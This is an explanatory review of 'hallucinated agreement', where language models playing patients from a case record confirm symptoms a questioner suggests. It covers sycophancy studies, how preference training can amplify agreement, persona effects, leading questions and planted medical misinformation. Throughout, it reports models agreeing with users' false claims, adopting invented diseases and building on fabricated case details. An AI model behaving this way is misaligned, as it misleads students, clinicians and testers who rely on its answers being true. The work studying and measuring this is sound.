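# Hallucinated agreement in language-model role-play: causes, detection and grounding against a reference record

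## What hallucinated agreement is

A developer can make a language model play a person by giving it a record, such as a patient's case history or a customer's account, and instructing it to answer questions as that person. The facts in its answers should come from the record, but sometimes they come from the questioner. For example, a student suggests a symptom and the simulated patient agrees, although the record rules the symptom out or doesn't mention it. "Hallucinated agreement" describes this failure, but it is not an established term, and no paper seems to define it. The closest published concept is "interactive hallucination", from *SHARP* (2024), a test in which one fictional character makes a claim to another, sometimes a ridiculous one, and seeks approval. Those claims come from a database of common sense, whereas hallucinated agreement concerns the facts about one particular person.

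### Who uses role-playing models

Patients are the best-studied case. Medical schools and counselling courses have long hired standardised patients, actors who play patients from a script, so that students can practise interviewing at low risk. Sabour, Ng and Huang (2026), in *PatientHub*, describe this practice as effective but costly, hard to scale, and difficult to extend to a wide range of backgrounds and symptoms. A language model costs little per conversation and can play any number of cases. Li and Lebai Lutfi, in *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education*, found 39 studies of these virtual patients from January 2020 to August 2025.

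*Application of AI-based virtual standardized patients in physician-patient communication training* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 82 medical students. In one arm, 42 students practised with four actors. The other 40 practised with a language model that worked from the same scripts. These students later scored slightly higher on a 25-item communication checklist, 18.5 points against 17.3. However, they had also received an automatic feedback report after every practice encounter, which the other group had not, so their higher scores cannot be attributed to the simulated patient alone.

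Developers want simulated patients for a different reason, because testing a doctor model first on people who are ill or in distress could expose them to harmful advice. In *CP-Env* (2025), a simulated hospital for testing doctor models, the patient's prompt gives its purpose as testing the hospital's procedures and "the doctor's diagnostic skills". Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, tested an AI psychiatric interviewer on 81 simulated cases and on human volunteers. Companies that build customer-service assistants similarly test them on simulated customers.

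### The patient as part of the measuring instrument

In all of these uses, the questioner learns about the case from the answers. If a simulated patient confirms a symptom it should not have, a student who reasons well from that answer will reach the wrong diagnosis, and an examiner who compares the diagnosis with the case file will mark the student down. The error can also make careless interviewers think they are right, because a simulated patient that agrees with every suggestion confirms whatever they already suspected. The checklist that Sun and colleagues used withholds a point for even one leading question, because an interviewer is supposed to find out what the patient has to report.

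*The Average Patient* (2026) measured how much hallucinated agreement can distort a test. Its interviews followed a fixed script covering the nine symptoms of the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. Seven models played patients whose personas gave a severity, such as "moderate", but didn't list symptoms. Language models then scored each transcript, and humans checked a subset. The simulated patients were scored as having all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts in 97.5 to 100% of interviews, compared with 49 to 85% of real respondents with the same total scores.

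When these patients are used to test an interviewer and rater together, a system that recognises absent symptoms scores about the same as one that marks every symptom present, because almost no symptoms are absent. The difference showed up only when the researchers gave the patient models real people's symptom profiles, in which about 19% of the eight symptoms were absent. The assessment system then matched the profiles on 96 to 98% of symptoms, while marking every symptom present would have matched on 81%. The system also judged severity more accurately for patients with real profiles, placing 42 to 61% of them in the right severity band, compared with 20 to 26% of patients who had been given only a severity.

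These records stated only a severity, and most of the patients exceeded it. Those with any label from mild to moderately severe scored above their band in 99 to 100% of interviews. The records left individual symptoms open, and the models filled the gap with symptoms typical of depression. The study is therefore strong evidence that the patient's answers limit the test and that gaps in a record matter. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a questioner suggests something the record rules out.

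### The definition and its three cases

Let R be the record and p a proposition that the questioner suggests. The suggestion may be a statement, a leading question or an ordinary yes-or-no question. There are three possibilities:

- R supports p: the record states p or implies it.
- R contradicts p: the record rules p out.
- R is silent on p: neither p nor its negation follows from the record.

Hallucinated agreement occurs when a role-playing model accepts a claim p that the reference record R does not support. The table classifies each kind of answer.

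| | Accepts p | Rejects p | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| R supports p | Correct | False denial, unless the persona gives a reason | Omission, unless the persona gives a reason |
| R contradicts p | Hallucinated agreement | Correct | Omission, unless the persona gives a reason |
| R is silent on p | Hallucinated agreement | Depends on the reading of silence | Depends on the reading of silence |

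In an invented example, a student interviews a language model that plays a 58-year-old man who has had a cough and a fever for three days. According to his record, he has no chest pain and takes metformin, a diabetes drug. The record has no entry about his ankles.

The student asks, "The chest pain is worse when you breathe in, isn't it?" and the model answers yes. Because the question assumes the patient has chest pain, the answer confirms both the pain and that breathing in makes it worse. The record contradicts both claims.

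The student asks, "Are your ankles swelling?" and the model again answers yes. This claim is unsupported because no one who wrote the case decided that the man has swollen ankles, although he might well have them and nothing in the record rules them out. The answer may lead the student to suspect heart failure.

Then the student asks, "So no regular medicines?" and the model answers, "No, none." This is also agreement, because the student suggested that the patient takes no regular medicines and the model accepted the suggestion, which the metformin entry contradicts. If the student had asked, "Do you take any regular medicines?", the same answer would have been a false denial but not agreement, because that question doesn't suggest an answer. Counting only "yes" answers will therefore miss hallucinated agreement that is worded as "no".

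The line between "supports" and "silent" is not always sharp. If the student asks the man whether he is diabetic, most doctors would probably take the metformin to mean yes, though some people take the drug for raised blood sugar that falls short of diabetes. A checker needs a rule for how much medical inference counts as "implies", and two careful checkers could choose different rules.

### Two readings of silence

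Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, distinguished two assumptions that a question-answering system can make about missing entries. Under the open-world assumption, the system gives only those answers that it can prove from the database. Under the closed-world assumption, it also concludes that a simple positive fact is false if it cannot prove that fact. The closed-world assumption suits a railway timetable, since a train that isn't listed doesn't run. The textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption* explains that, under the open-world assumption, an agent does not know everything and so cannot conclude anything from a missing entry.

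On the closed-world reading, a role-playing model treats anything not recorded as false, so the man should answer that his ankles are fine. On the open-world reading, it treats anything not recorded as unknown, so he should answer that he hasn't noticed or can't say.

Both replies have drawbacks. "My ankles are fine" is a clinical finding that the case author never wrote, and a student could use it to argue against heart failure. "I can't say" adds no finding, but it sounds odd from a man who could look at his ankles. It is much more natural when the missing detail is a blood result. The patient prompt in *Beyond the Individual* (2026) forbids invention and has the patient say that they cannot provide details missing from the case, such as exact numerical values. The prompt in *ClinDEF* (2025) instead allows the patient to improvise.

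Doctors' judgements don't settle which behaviour is more lifelike. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared two patient simulators over 41 scenarios. They tended to favour the one that gave vague but plausible answers, because real patients often struggle to describe symptoms precisely. But one physician stressed that real patients can usually say roughly where a symptom is. Each pair of physicians agreed in only 29 to 42% of scenarios.

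Answering yes to a positive suggestion, such as the one about the ankles, is wrong on both readings, which differ only on what the right answer would have been. With a negative suggestion, the readings can disagree about whether the model made an error. If the student asks, "No swelling in the ankles, then?" and the model answers "No", the reply is correct on the closed-world reading but unsupported on the open-world reading. An error rate for negatively phrased questions is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state which reading they used.

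### What human actors learn to do

Standardised patients face the same gaps, since no script anticipates every question. Peters, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Role script template for Simulated Participants (SPs)*, give a basic rule that whatever the script does not contain is "normal, unknown, or to be negated". The actor should also answer only what the student asks. The rule carries some weight because nineteen committee members from the German-speaking countries worked on the template over ten rounds, with reviews from eleven experienced actors, according to the accompanying article, *Development of a standardized role script template for simulated participant scenarios*. But it combines the two readings of silence. "Normal" and "to be negated" belong to the closed world and "unknown" to the open one, and the actor has to judge which fits.

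A good script reduces the need for that judgement. The worked example from Peters and colleagues is a bookseller with a slipped disc in her neck, and her script lists negatives as well as complaints: no fever, no night sweats, no weight loss, no allergies. If a student suggests she has a fever, the actor can use the script to deny it. The script doesn't mention dizziness, so if a student asks about that, the actor falls back on the basic rule.

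In the case template from the Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE, 2017), case authors decide in advance how to handle relatives who are not in the script, a common gap. The sample instructions include adding no further family members, treating any others as alive and well, and being unsure about the paternal grandparents. More generally, under the template, standardised patients improvise "only when necessary" and in keeping with the case.

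Actors in the focus groups of *Capturing and cultivating the simulated patient/participant (SP) experience* saw no harm in making up a name for the patient's dog, but they recognised that they should not give away anything that might take learners "on a different path". Oklahoma State University's *Standardized Patient Handbook* (2024) sets a similar limit. Teaching staff may ask an actor to play the patient as more or less anxious, but adding a symptom that the original case lacks is "not acceptable", because every other actor in the same role would then have to change too. By that standard, an actor should not invent the swollen ankles.

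### Neighbouring failures

Sycophancy is the concept closest to hallucinated agreement. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) gives the popular definition, a model's tendency to produce answers that align with the user's beliefs rather than truthful ones. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) widens it to include affirming a user's preferences or self-image in ways that compromise independent judgement, and does not require the answer to be false. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) also treats the orientation towards pleasing as central. Hallucinated agreement does not require the questioner to hold a belief or the model to agree for any particular reason. The student who asks about swollen ankles may have no opinion about them, and the reply is wrong whether it came from a trained tendency to agree or from a guess about what coughing patients tend to have.

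The two do overlap. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts a reply as sycophantic agreement when the model echoes a user's false claim even though it answers a neutral prompt correctly. With the record as the standard of truth, the chest-pain reply meets this definition if the same model answers "no" to a plain "Any chest pain?". The ankle reply can't meet it, because the record contains no right answer for the model to give.

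Role-playing models also invent facts that nobody suggested. If the man mentions, unprompted, that his wife had pneumonia last winter, the claim is unsupported, but he isn't agreeing with anyone. *MentalHospital* (2026) uses a hallucination rate that counts any unsupported symptom, history, experience or causal explanation, whether or not the questioner suggested it. Anyone who wants to know whether questioners are suggesting the facts that patients invent has to count the two kinds separately, because rewording a question could only prevent the claims that the question prompted.

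Finally, persona noise is falsehood that the model was instructed to produce. Test designers may want a patient who is vague, forgetful or evasive. One script in *MedDialBench* (2026) has the patient deny vomiting and later admit to it, and say that an episode lasted 10 to 15 minutes and later agree that it was closer to three. A model that follows this script is behaving correctly, but a checker given only the medical facts would wrongly count the early denial as an error. *VeriSim* (2026) has separate items on its rating form for whether the patient mentioned a symptom outside the true case and how well the patient showed the assigned noise.

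### Precision, recall and kappa

Researchers who count such errors regularly use three statistics. Precision is the share of the replies flagged by a checker that are really errors, and recall is the share of the real errors that the checker flags. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance: κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance.

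Kappa matters here because errors are usually rare, so raw agreement can be high even between raters who judge at random. In *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), two senior physicians compared each patient turn in 32 simulated consultations with the source record and judged 96.9% of the turns consistent with it. Two raters who each marked that share of turns consistent at random would agree on about 94% of turns. The reported kappa was 0.98, which means that the physicians disagreed on roughly one turn in 800. The 96.9% should be read with a little caution, since the physicians were told to pass every turn without clinical content, including greetings.

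## How training and persona push a model towards yes

One explanation for hallucinated agreement is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people often prefer replies that agree with them. Most of the evidence for this comes from assistants that aren't playing a character. The evidence from models that are is more limited, and some of it conflicts with this explanation.

### How preference training can reward agreement

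Preference training usually starts with the model writing several replies to the same message and human raters picking the ones they prefer. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, which tends to give the preferred replies higher scores. Finally, they adjust the original model to produce higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The scores depend on the raters' judgement alone to favour true replies over false ones. If raters tend to pick replies that match the user's opinion, agreement earns a higher score and the model learns to agree more.

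In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence from existing preference data that raters are more likely to prefer a reply if it matches the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic reply to a correct one. All five assistants the researchers tested were consistently sycophantic.

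Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the final training step increases agreement. Let π_base(y | x) be the probability that the model gives reply y to message x before this step. Let r(x, y) be the reply's score and β the strength of the training. In an idealised version of the procedure, the new probability is

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z(x),

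where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Now let A be 1 if a reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Training changes the rate of agreement by

Cov(A, e^(β·r)) / Z(x),

where the covariance is taken over the replies of the untrained model. Agreement therefore rises exactly when agreeing replies tend to have the larger values of e^(β·r). If the training is weak, it is enough to compare averages: agreement rises if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones.

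Suppose that every agreeing reply scores one point more than every other reply, and that β is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.7. A model that agreed 20% of the time now agrees about 40% of the time, but one that agreed 1% of the time still agrees less than 3% of the time. Training therefore adds little agreement when the model already gives a different answer almost every time. For role-play, this suggests that preference training should do the least harm where the record states the answer plainly, and more where the record does not give the answer and both answers look plausible. The paper's experiments did not test this prediction, because they used general-knowledge questions rather than records.

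In those experiments, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to each question, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. On these prompts, optimising against the reward model by picking the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common, and the effect grew with the number of replies. On most prompts, however, the corrections scored higher, and the same procedure made sycophancy rarer.

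### How much raters prefer agreement

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, doubt that raters want agreement in general. They graded replies in three sets of human preference data, separating deserved agreement from agreement with claims that needed correcting. They subtracted how often raters preferred the less agreeable reply from how often they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which records the choices of paid crowdworkers, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. In all three, the two replies were most often equally agreeable.

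Much of this preference was reasonable, since raters in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena favoured agreement with valid factual claims by over 14 points. When a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid and deserved correction, Chatbot Arena raters still favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

These findings weaken the preference explanation without ruling it out. Training can amplify a small difference, and a model that is rewarded for agreeing with users who are right may learn to agree with users in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise that possibility, but they only examined the raters' choices and did not train a model on them.

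The researchers trained models on scores from an LLM judge, a language model that takes the place of human raters. They had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The instructions for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", although nobody had asked for sycophancy. The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using instructions that emphasised each value and, separately, instructions that emphasised its opposite. Emphasising the value produced more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values, but the averages were close (39.9% against 36.9%). The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, emphasising the value increased inappropriate agreement for some and reduced it for others.

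### Whether the habit survives a change of role

Giving an assistant model a patient's record doesn't undo its earlier training, and the student's questions arrive where a user's messages normally would. A trained tendency to agree could therefore plausibly carry over into the role-play. But prompts can change a model's behaviour a great deal, so the claim needs evidence.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to their default assistant persona. Deliberate prompting can move a model away from the assistant end of this direction, and so can some ordinary conversations. A model playing a patient may therefore have lost some of its assistant behaviour, but we can't infer from this whether it has also become less inclined to agree.

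Models do seem to keep some assistant behaviour when playing a character. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and used language models to score how well they stayed in character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Models had particular trouble with traits such as "deceitful" and "manipulative". Yi and colleagues blame safety training, but there may be other reasons, such as the fact that villains made up only 2.6% of the portrayals in the source collection. The result is also more relevant to patients who lie or hide things than to a man who has no chest pain, since he can say so without being unpleasant.

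Simulated therapy clients are a closer comparison. In *Beyond Compliance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that these clients are unrealistically compliant because the underlying models have had alignment training. They also blame the available counselling transcripts, which contain little resistance because ethical and privacy rules filter it out. They retrained an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,849 counselling sessions, most of them rewritten to include a resistant client, and report that it plays difficult clients much better than existing simulators.

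In *PatientAct*, Sabour, NG and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint, that simulated clients accept a therapist's reinterpretations without resistance, but they blame client profiles that don't explain why the person behaves as they do, and simulators that treat every topic as equally easy to talk about. Their system works out the client's emotional reaction and behaviour before it writes each reply, and they too report large improvements. Since both remedies helped, the improvements don't show which explanation is right, and both could be. Accepting a new view of one's feelings is also different from confirming a symptom that the record rules out.

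A direct test would give one model a patient's file and ask it the same leading questions twice, once while it acts as an assistant reading the file and once while it plays the patient. It would repeat this with the version of the model from before preference training. None of these studies makes that comparison.

### Agreeing with friends

In *SHARP*, the model does play a character, the protagonist of a well-known story. Other characters put common-sense claims to the protagonist. Harry Potter, for example, might hear one from his friend Ron or his enemy Malfoy. The claims come from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. The researchers made some of them false by adding a negation, substituting an opposite or mixing up the things involved, which gave 472 true claims and 481 false ones, such as "Lions are herbivores". GPT-3.5 classified each reply as for the claim, against it or neutral,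 and matched human labels 94% of the time in Chinese and 92% in English.

The two main measures are

SR = (false claims that the protagonist supports or stays neutral on) / (all false claims)

AR = (true claims that the protagonist opposes or stays neutral on) / (all true claims),

where SR is the sycophancy rate and AR the adversary rate. A neutral answer counts as an error in both. The table gives the results for five role-playing models, one of them in two languages, with the sycophancy rate of the backbone, the general model from which each was built.

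| Model and language | Sycophancy rate | Adversary rate | Sycophancy rate of backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neeko, English | 11.85% | 76.57% | 83.78% |
| ChatHaruhi, Chinese | 17.74% | 21.43% | 17.88% |
| CharacterGLM, Chinese | 21.04% | 23.62% | 13.31% |
| CharacterLLM, English | 40.50% | 67.20% | 94.59% |
| ChatHaruhi, English | 53.43% | 18.70% | 24.95% |
| Pygmalion, English | 75.88% | 59.87% | 83.78% |

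A low sycophancy rate means little unless the model also accepts true claims. Neeko had the lowest sycophancy rate, but it failed to accept three-quarters of the true claims. A simulated patient that behaved the same way would rarely confirm a false suggestion, but it would deny or dodge much of its own record.

Training on character dialogue did not have a consistent effect. Sycophancy rose clearly in two of the six comparisons, barely changed in one and fell in the three models built on LLaMA or LLaMA 2. Those two backbones had very high rates partly because the scoring rule counts neutral answers as sycophantic. LLaMA's 94.59% consists of 32% support for false claims and 62% neutral answers. These comparisons also provide little evidence about preference training, because the role-playing models learned by imitating dialogue and some of the backbones had already had alignment training.

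The clearest result is that protagonists supported false claims from friends more often than false claims from enemies, by 15.7 percentage points in Chinese and 8.7 in English. They also opposed true claims more often when an enemy made them. These figures leave out Pygmalion and one comedy script. With both included, the differences for false claims shrink to 10.5 points in Chinese and 5.1 in English.

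For a game, this may be good acting, and the researchers treat it partly as a sign that the model understands relationships. In a medical interview it would be a fault, because the patient should report the same symptoms to a friendly student and an unfriendly one. A patient's trust in a doctor might have the same effect as friendship in these stories, but that is a guess, because *SHARP* has no medical interviews. ChatHaruhi's sycophancy rate in English rose from 53% to 59% when the researchers told it to stick to the facts and avoid flattery. All of these models are built on small backbones from around 2023, so the percentages shouldn't be read as estimates for current models.

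### Agreeable personas

The character's personality can matter too. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 13 small open-weight models (0.6 to 20 billion parameters) on 275 personas that ranged from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. To measure each persona's agreeableness, the model rated how well the statements in a 40-item personality questionnaire, covering trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy, fitted the character. Each persona then answered 4,950 prompts in which a user gave an opinion and asked for agreement. A program classified the answers by keywords and patterns, and scored full agreement as 1, partial agreement as 0.5 and disagreement as 0.

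In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas were significantly more sycophantic, with correlations ranging from 0.22 in MiniCPM4 8B to 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything regardless of persona, so its personas could not differ. Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B had weak negative correlations. GPT-OSS 20B, the largest model in the study, had a moderate negative correlation of −0.48, so its more agreeable personas agreed slightly less.

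However, the same nine models were usually less sycophantic with a persona than as a plain assistant. The average sycophancy score fell most in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.36 to 0.05, and nearly all of its personas scored clearly below the plain assistant. The strongest correlation in the study therefore comes from a model whose personas were seldom sycophantic. In Gemma 3 1B, the average score rose from 0.37 to 0.59 with personas.

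This counts against the idea that role-play itself makes a model compliant. It also suggests that a patient described as warm and cooperative may agree more often than one described as blunt, even if their medical records are identical. But the prompts asked for opinions on subjects such as ethics and politics, where a character with no stated view can agree without contradicting anything. A patient with "no chest pain" on record would contradict that record by agreeing that they had chest pain. The study therefore shows that personality affects agreement in role-play, but not that it overrides a recorded fact.

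### What the model knows about the other speaker

Several recent studies found that assistants agree more when they have information about the user. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and had models give personal advice with and without that history. A short memory profile of the user raised excessive agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% in Claude Sonnet 4. Llama 4 Scout was more affected by the conversations themselves, and even conversations that did not come from the user raised its agreement by 15%. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the user's profile or the user's conversations.

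Bhattacharjee and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with invented users. Across 14 models, a one-paragraph profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points when placed directly before the message. The increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile made little difference, and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly reduced agreement, so the longer prompt did not cause the increase.

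These results apply less directly to simulated patients, because in both studies the profile describes the person the model is talking to, while a patient record describes the person the model is playing. They would apply more directly to a simulation whose prompt also described the student or doctor, for example as a senior consultant who suspects heart failure.

The model's own role may also matter. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested nine models and found that information about the user generally made them more emotionally validating. It also made models giving open-ended personal advice more willing to challenge the way the user framed a problem, while models debating the user as a peer became more open to the user's position. In ten-round debates, Qwen3 235B gave up its position significantly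 more often when the opponent's arguments drew on invented personal experience. The two roles involved different tasks, however, so the difference may not come from the role alone. A model playing a patient is neither an adviser nor a debating partner, and on factual questions Kelley and Riedl found that personalisation did not systematically increase sycophancy.

Newer models still give in to a patient's mistaken diagnosis when they play the doctor. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a patient pressed a mistaken diagnosis for three turns. When it closely resembled the right one, models adopted it in 32.1% of conversations on average. The two best performers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, adopted it in 10.7% and 15.7%. Some of this is instability rather than agreement, because GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of these conversations, mostly to one the patient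 had not suggested. A doctor also has to reason towards an uncertain diagnosis, while a simulated patient often only has to repeat its record.

The subject of a question may affect sycophancy more than the choice of model does. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of 500 medical questions, found that grounding reduced sycophancy in both single-turn and multi-turn conversations. In the multi-turn test, a question one standard deviation above average had about 16 times the usual odds of a sycophantic answer, compared with 5.6 times for a model one standard deviation above average. Questions about epidemiology and risk factors had a sycophancy rate of 16.6%, against 1.8 to 5.5% for other categories. If simulated patients vary in the same way, a model's overall error rate will depend heavily on which questions the testers ask.

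### Evidence against a general lean towards yes

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever statement a question contains, which is called acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this bias and did not find it. The models gave one-word answers to questions about legal texts. In the neutral version, they chose between two options, such as "valid" and "void". In the other versions, they answered yes or no to a question about the first option. The table gives the share of English items on which each model accepted the first option, calculated from Braun's counts.

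| Model | Choice of two options | "Is this…?" | "Do you agree…?" | "Don't you agree…?" | "Do you disagree…?" (answer "no") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 75% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 49% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 80% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 42% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 47% | 43% |

Every model accepted the first option less often when it had to answer yes or no. Braun concludes that, in English, models lean towards the word "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. This is well supported where "no" means disagreement, but where it means agreement, the conclusion depends on the comparison. In the neutral version, GPT-4o chose the first option 2,129 times and the second 1,265 times. If its choices had stayed the same, it would have answered "no" to the "Do you disagree…?" questions 2,129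 times, but it did so 1,476 times. Braun compares this with the 1,265 choices of the second option and counts a rise, but it is a fall from the 2,129 choices of the first. The counts fit a tendency to reject the first option at least as well as a preference for the word "no".

Either way, a general habit of saying yes would have produced the opposite result on the plain questions. The table also shows some effect of pressure. All five models said yes more often to "Do you agree…?" than to the plain question, and more often again to "Don't you agree…?", although a yes to that last form is ambiguous. How much a question's wording encourages a false yes is therefore separate from whether models generally favour the word "yes". The study is a limited guide to role-play because the models had no persona, it used only legal texts, and the German and Polish results had no consistent pattern.

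Role-playing models don't say yes to everything. The simulated patients in *The Average Patient* had nearly every typical symptom of depression. But when 17 models filled in questionnaires that included less typical symptoms, they reported some of these less often than real people with the same total scores. For example, they reported fainting spells in 21% of cases, compared with 76% for the real respondents. A general tendency to agree would have made them report both kinds of symptom more often. The pattern fits better with the researchers' view that a model gives the answer typical of the condition, which is no for an unusual symptom.

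## How the question and the case invite a false yes

The student's question, the wording of the record, the persona and the conversation so far can also lead the model to a false yes. There is good evidence that simulated patients fill in details typical of a disease, and that assistants accept assumptions built into a question. There is much weaker evidence that models misread negative entries, that confused or anxious personas prompt models to invent details, or that one false yes leads to another.

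### Questions that assume their answer

The student asks whether the man's chest pain is worse when he breathes in. This question presupposes the pain, meaning it treats the pain as something both speakers already accept. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of false assumptions in political questions, lists expressions that have this effect in its annotation guidelines. "Has Anna skipped school again?" presupposes that she has skipped it before. Similarly, "Has the chest pain come back?" presupposes that the man has had chest pain before.

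Such questions are hard to answer correctly, because answering "no" also accepts the presupposition. If the man replies that breathing makes no difference, the student will still write down chest pain. To answer correctly, the man has to say that he has no pain instead of answering yes or no.

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, 2026) measured the effect of such wording with about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five prompts: a neutral question, a question hinting at belief in the claim, a question treating it as established, a request for an article supporting it, and a demand for such an article with evidence. Models agreed more often as the assumption grew stronger, whether the claim was true or false. With reasoning switched on, six models failed to reject 26 to 42% of false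 claims averaged over the five prompts, and 37 to 70% when the prompt was a demand. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points.

These figures probably overstate the risk from an ordinary leading question. The last two versions also ask the model to argue for the claim, which a student would not ask a patient to do. The models had to rely on their own knowledge, whereas the man's prompt contains the words "no chest pain".

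### False details planted in a case

A false detail can also appear among the facts of the case given to the model. Mahmud Omar, Vera Sorin and colleagues tested this in a study published in *Communications Medicine* in August 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, they wrote fictional cases that each contained one invented disease, symptom or test. They gave each case to the models twice, once without guidance and once with a one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate.

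Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) reports a test of six models on 300 cases. A reply counted as a failure if it endorsed the invented detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. Without the caution, failure rates ranged from 50% to 82.7%. Making the models' output less random had no real effect. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, later ran the same kind of test on GPT-5.

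| | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o without a warning and much better with one. It could apparently recognise most of the invented details but usually didn't question them unless warned. A warning might also make a model doubt genuine details, which these rates don't measure. The problem extends beyond invented terms. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 study of nine models, using more than a million prompts, in which models could repeat false medical claims from realistic hospital notes and social-media discussions.

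The models in these studies were reading a case as an assistant would, rather than playing a patient, and the false detail was part of the case. In hallucinated agreement, the case is right and the false detail is in the question, so the model can check the detail against the case. The planted-detail studies therefore support the general point that models tend to build on what they read, but their rates are weak evidence of how often a simulated patient would confirm chest pain that its record rules out.

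### How wrong the suggestion is

A model might resist a wild suggestion and still accept a plausible one. *The Patient Is Always Right?* tested this by keeping each of 1,391 cases fixed and varying only the diagnosis that the patient believed in: the correct one, a close alternative, an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ, or an invented disease such as "Avernex syndrome". The patient repeated the belief for three turns without adding symptoms, so new evidence could not explain a change of diagnosis. Two control patients named no diagnosis. One asked neutral follow-up questions and the other expressed mild doubt.

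Doctor models adopted the wrong belief in 23.2% of conversations on average, excluding the unrelated-organ cases, which the researchers could not score this way. Eight of the nine models resisted better as the belief became less plausible. But Gemma 3 27B still adopted the invented disease in 50.0% of conversations, while Claude Sonnet 5 never did. Four of the seven open-weight models accepted an invented disease more often than a real but unrelated one.

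The leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of conversations with control patients, who expressed only mild doubt. It changed less often with three of the four personas that argued for a particular disease. Much of what looks like agreement with a belief may therefore be a reaction to the objection itself.

The same design would work for simulated patients. A researcher could keep the man's record fixed and suggest chest pain, swollen ankles or an invented syndrome, with "Are you sure?" as a control. The percentages don't apply to simulated patients, because a doctor model may have good reason to reconsider an uncertain diagnosis, but a student's doubt doesn't make the entry "no chest pain" any less certain.

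A symptom suggested to a simulated patient can also be wrong in two ways, where the doctor study had to measure only one. It can contradict the patient's record, or it can be out of place in the illness the record suggests. This man's cough and fever suggest pneumonia. Chest pain contradicts his record but is common in pneumonia, while swollen ankles contradict nothing in the record but don't fit pneumonia. Chest pain may therefore sound more natural than swollen ankles, even though it is more clearly wrong.

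### Filling in the typical case

A model that knows the usual symptoms of pneumonia may confirm the chest pain because it is one of them. If this is the cause, the model should say yes to chest pain and no to swollen ankles, whereas a leading question could produce a yes to both.

*The Average Patient* gives the idea a precise form. Suppose a questionnaire has K questions, and that for a condition of severity s, question k has a typical answer ℓ_k(s). The hypothesis is that the model gives this typical answer with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is small. If every typical answer is above "not at all", the chance that a patient reports every symptom is at least

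1 − Kε.

With nine questions and an ε of 0.02, that is at least 82%. The patients come out nearly identical even without any tendency to please the questioner. The hypothesis predicts totals of 9, 18 and 27 for mild, moderate and severe depression on the depression questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 27. The models' median totals were 12, 17 and 25, so the mild patients were more ill than predicted.

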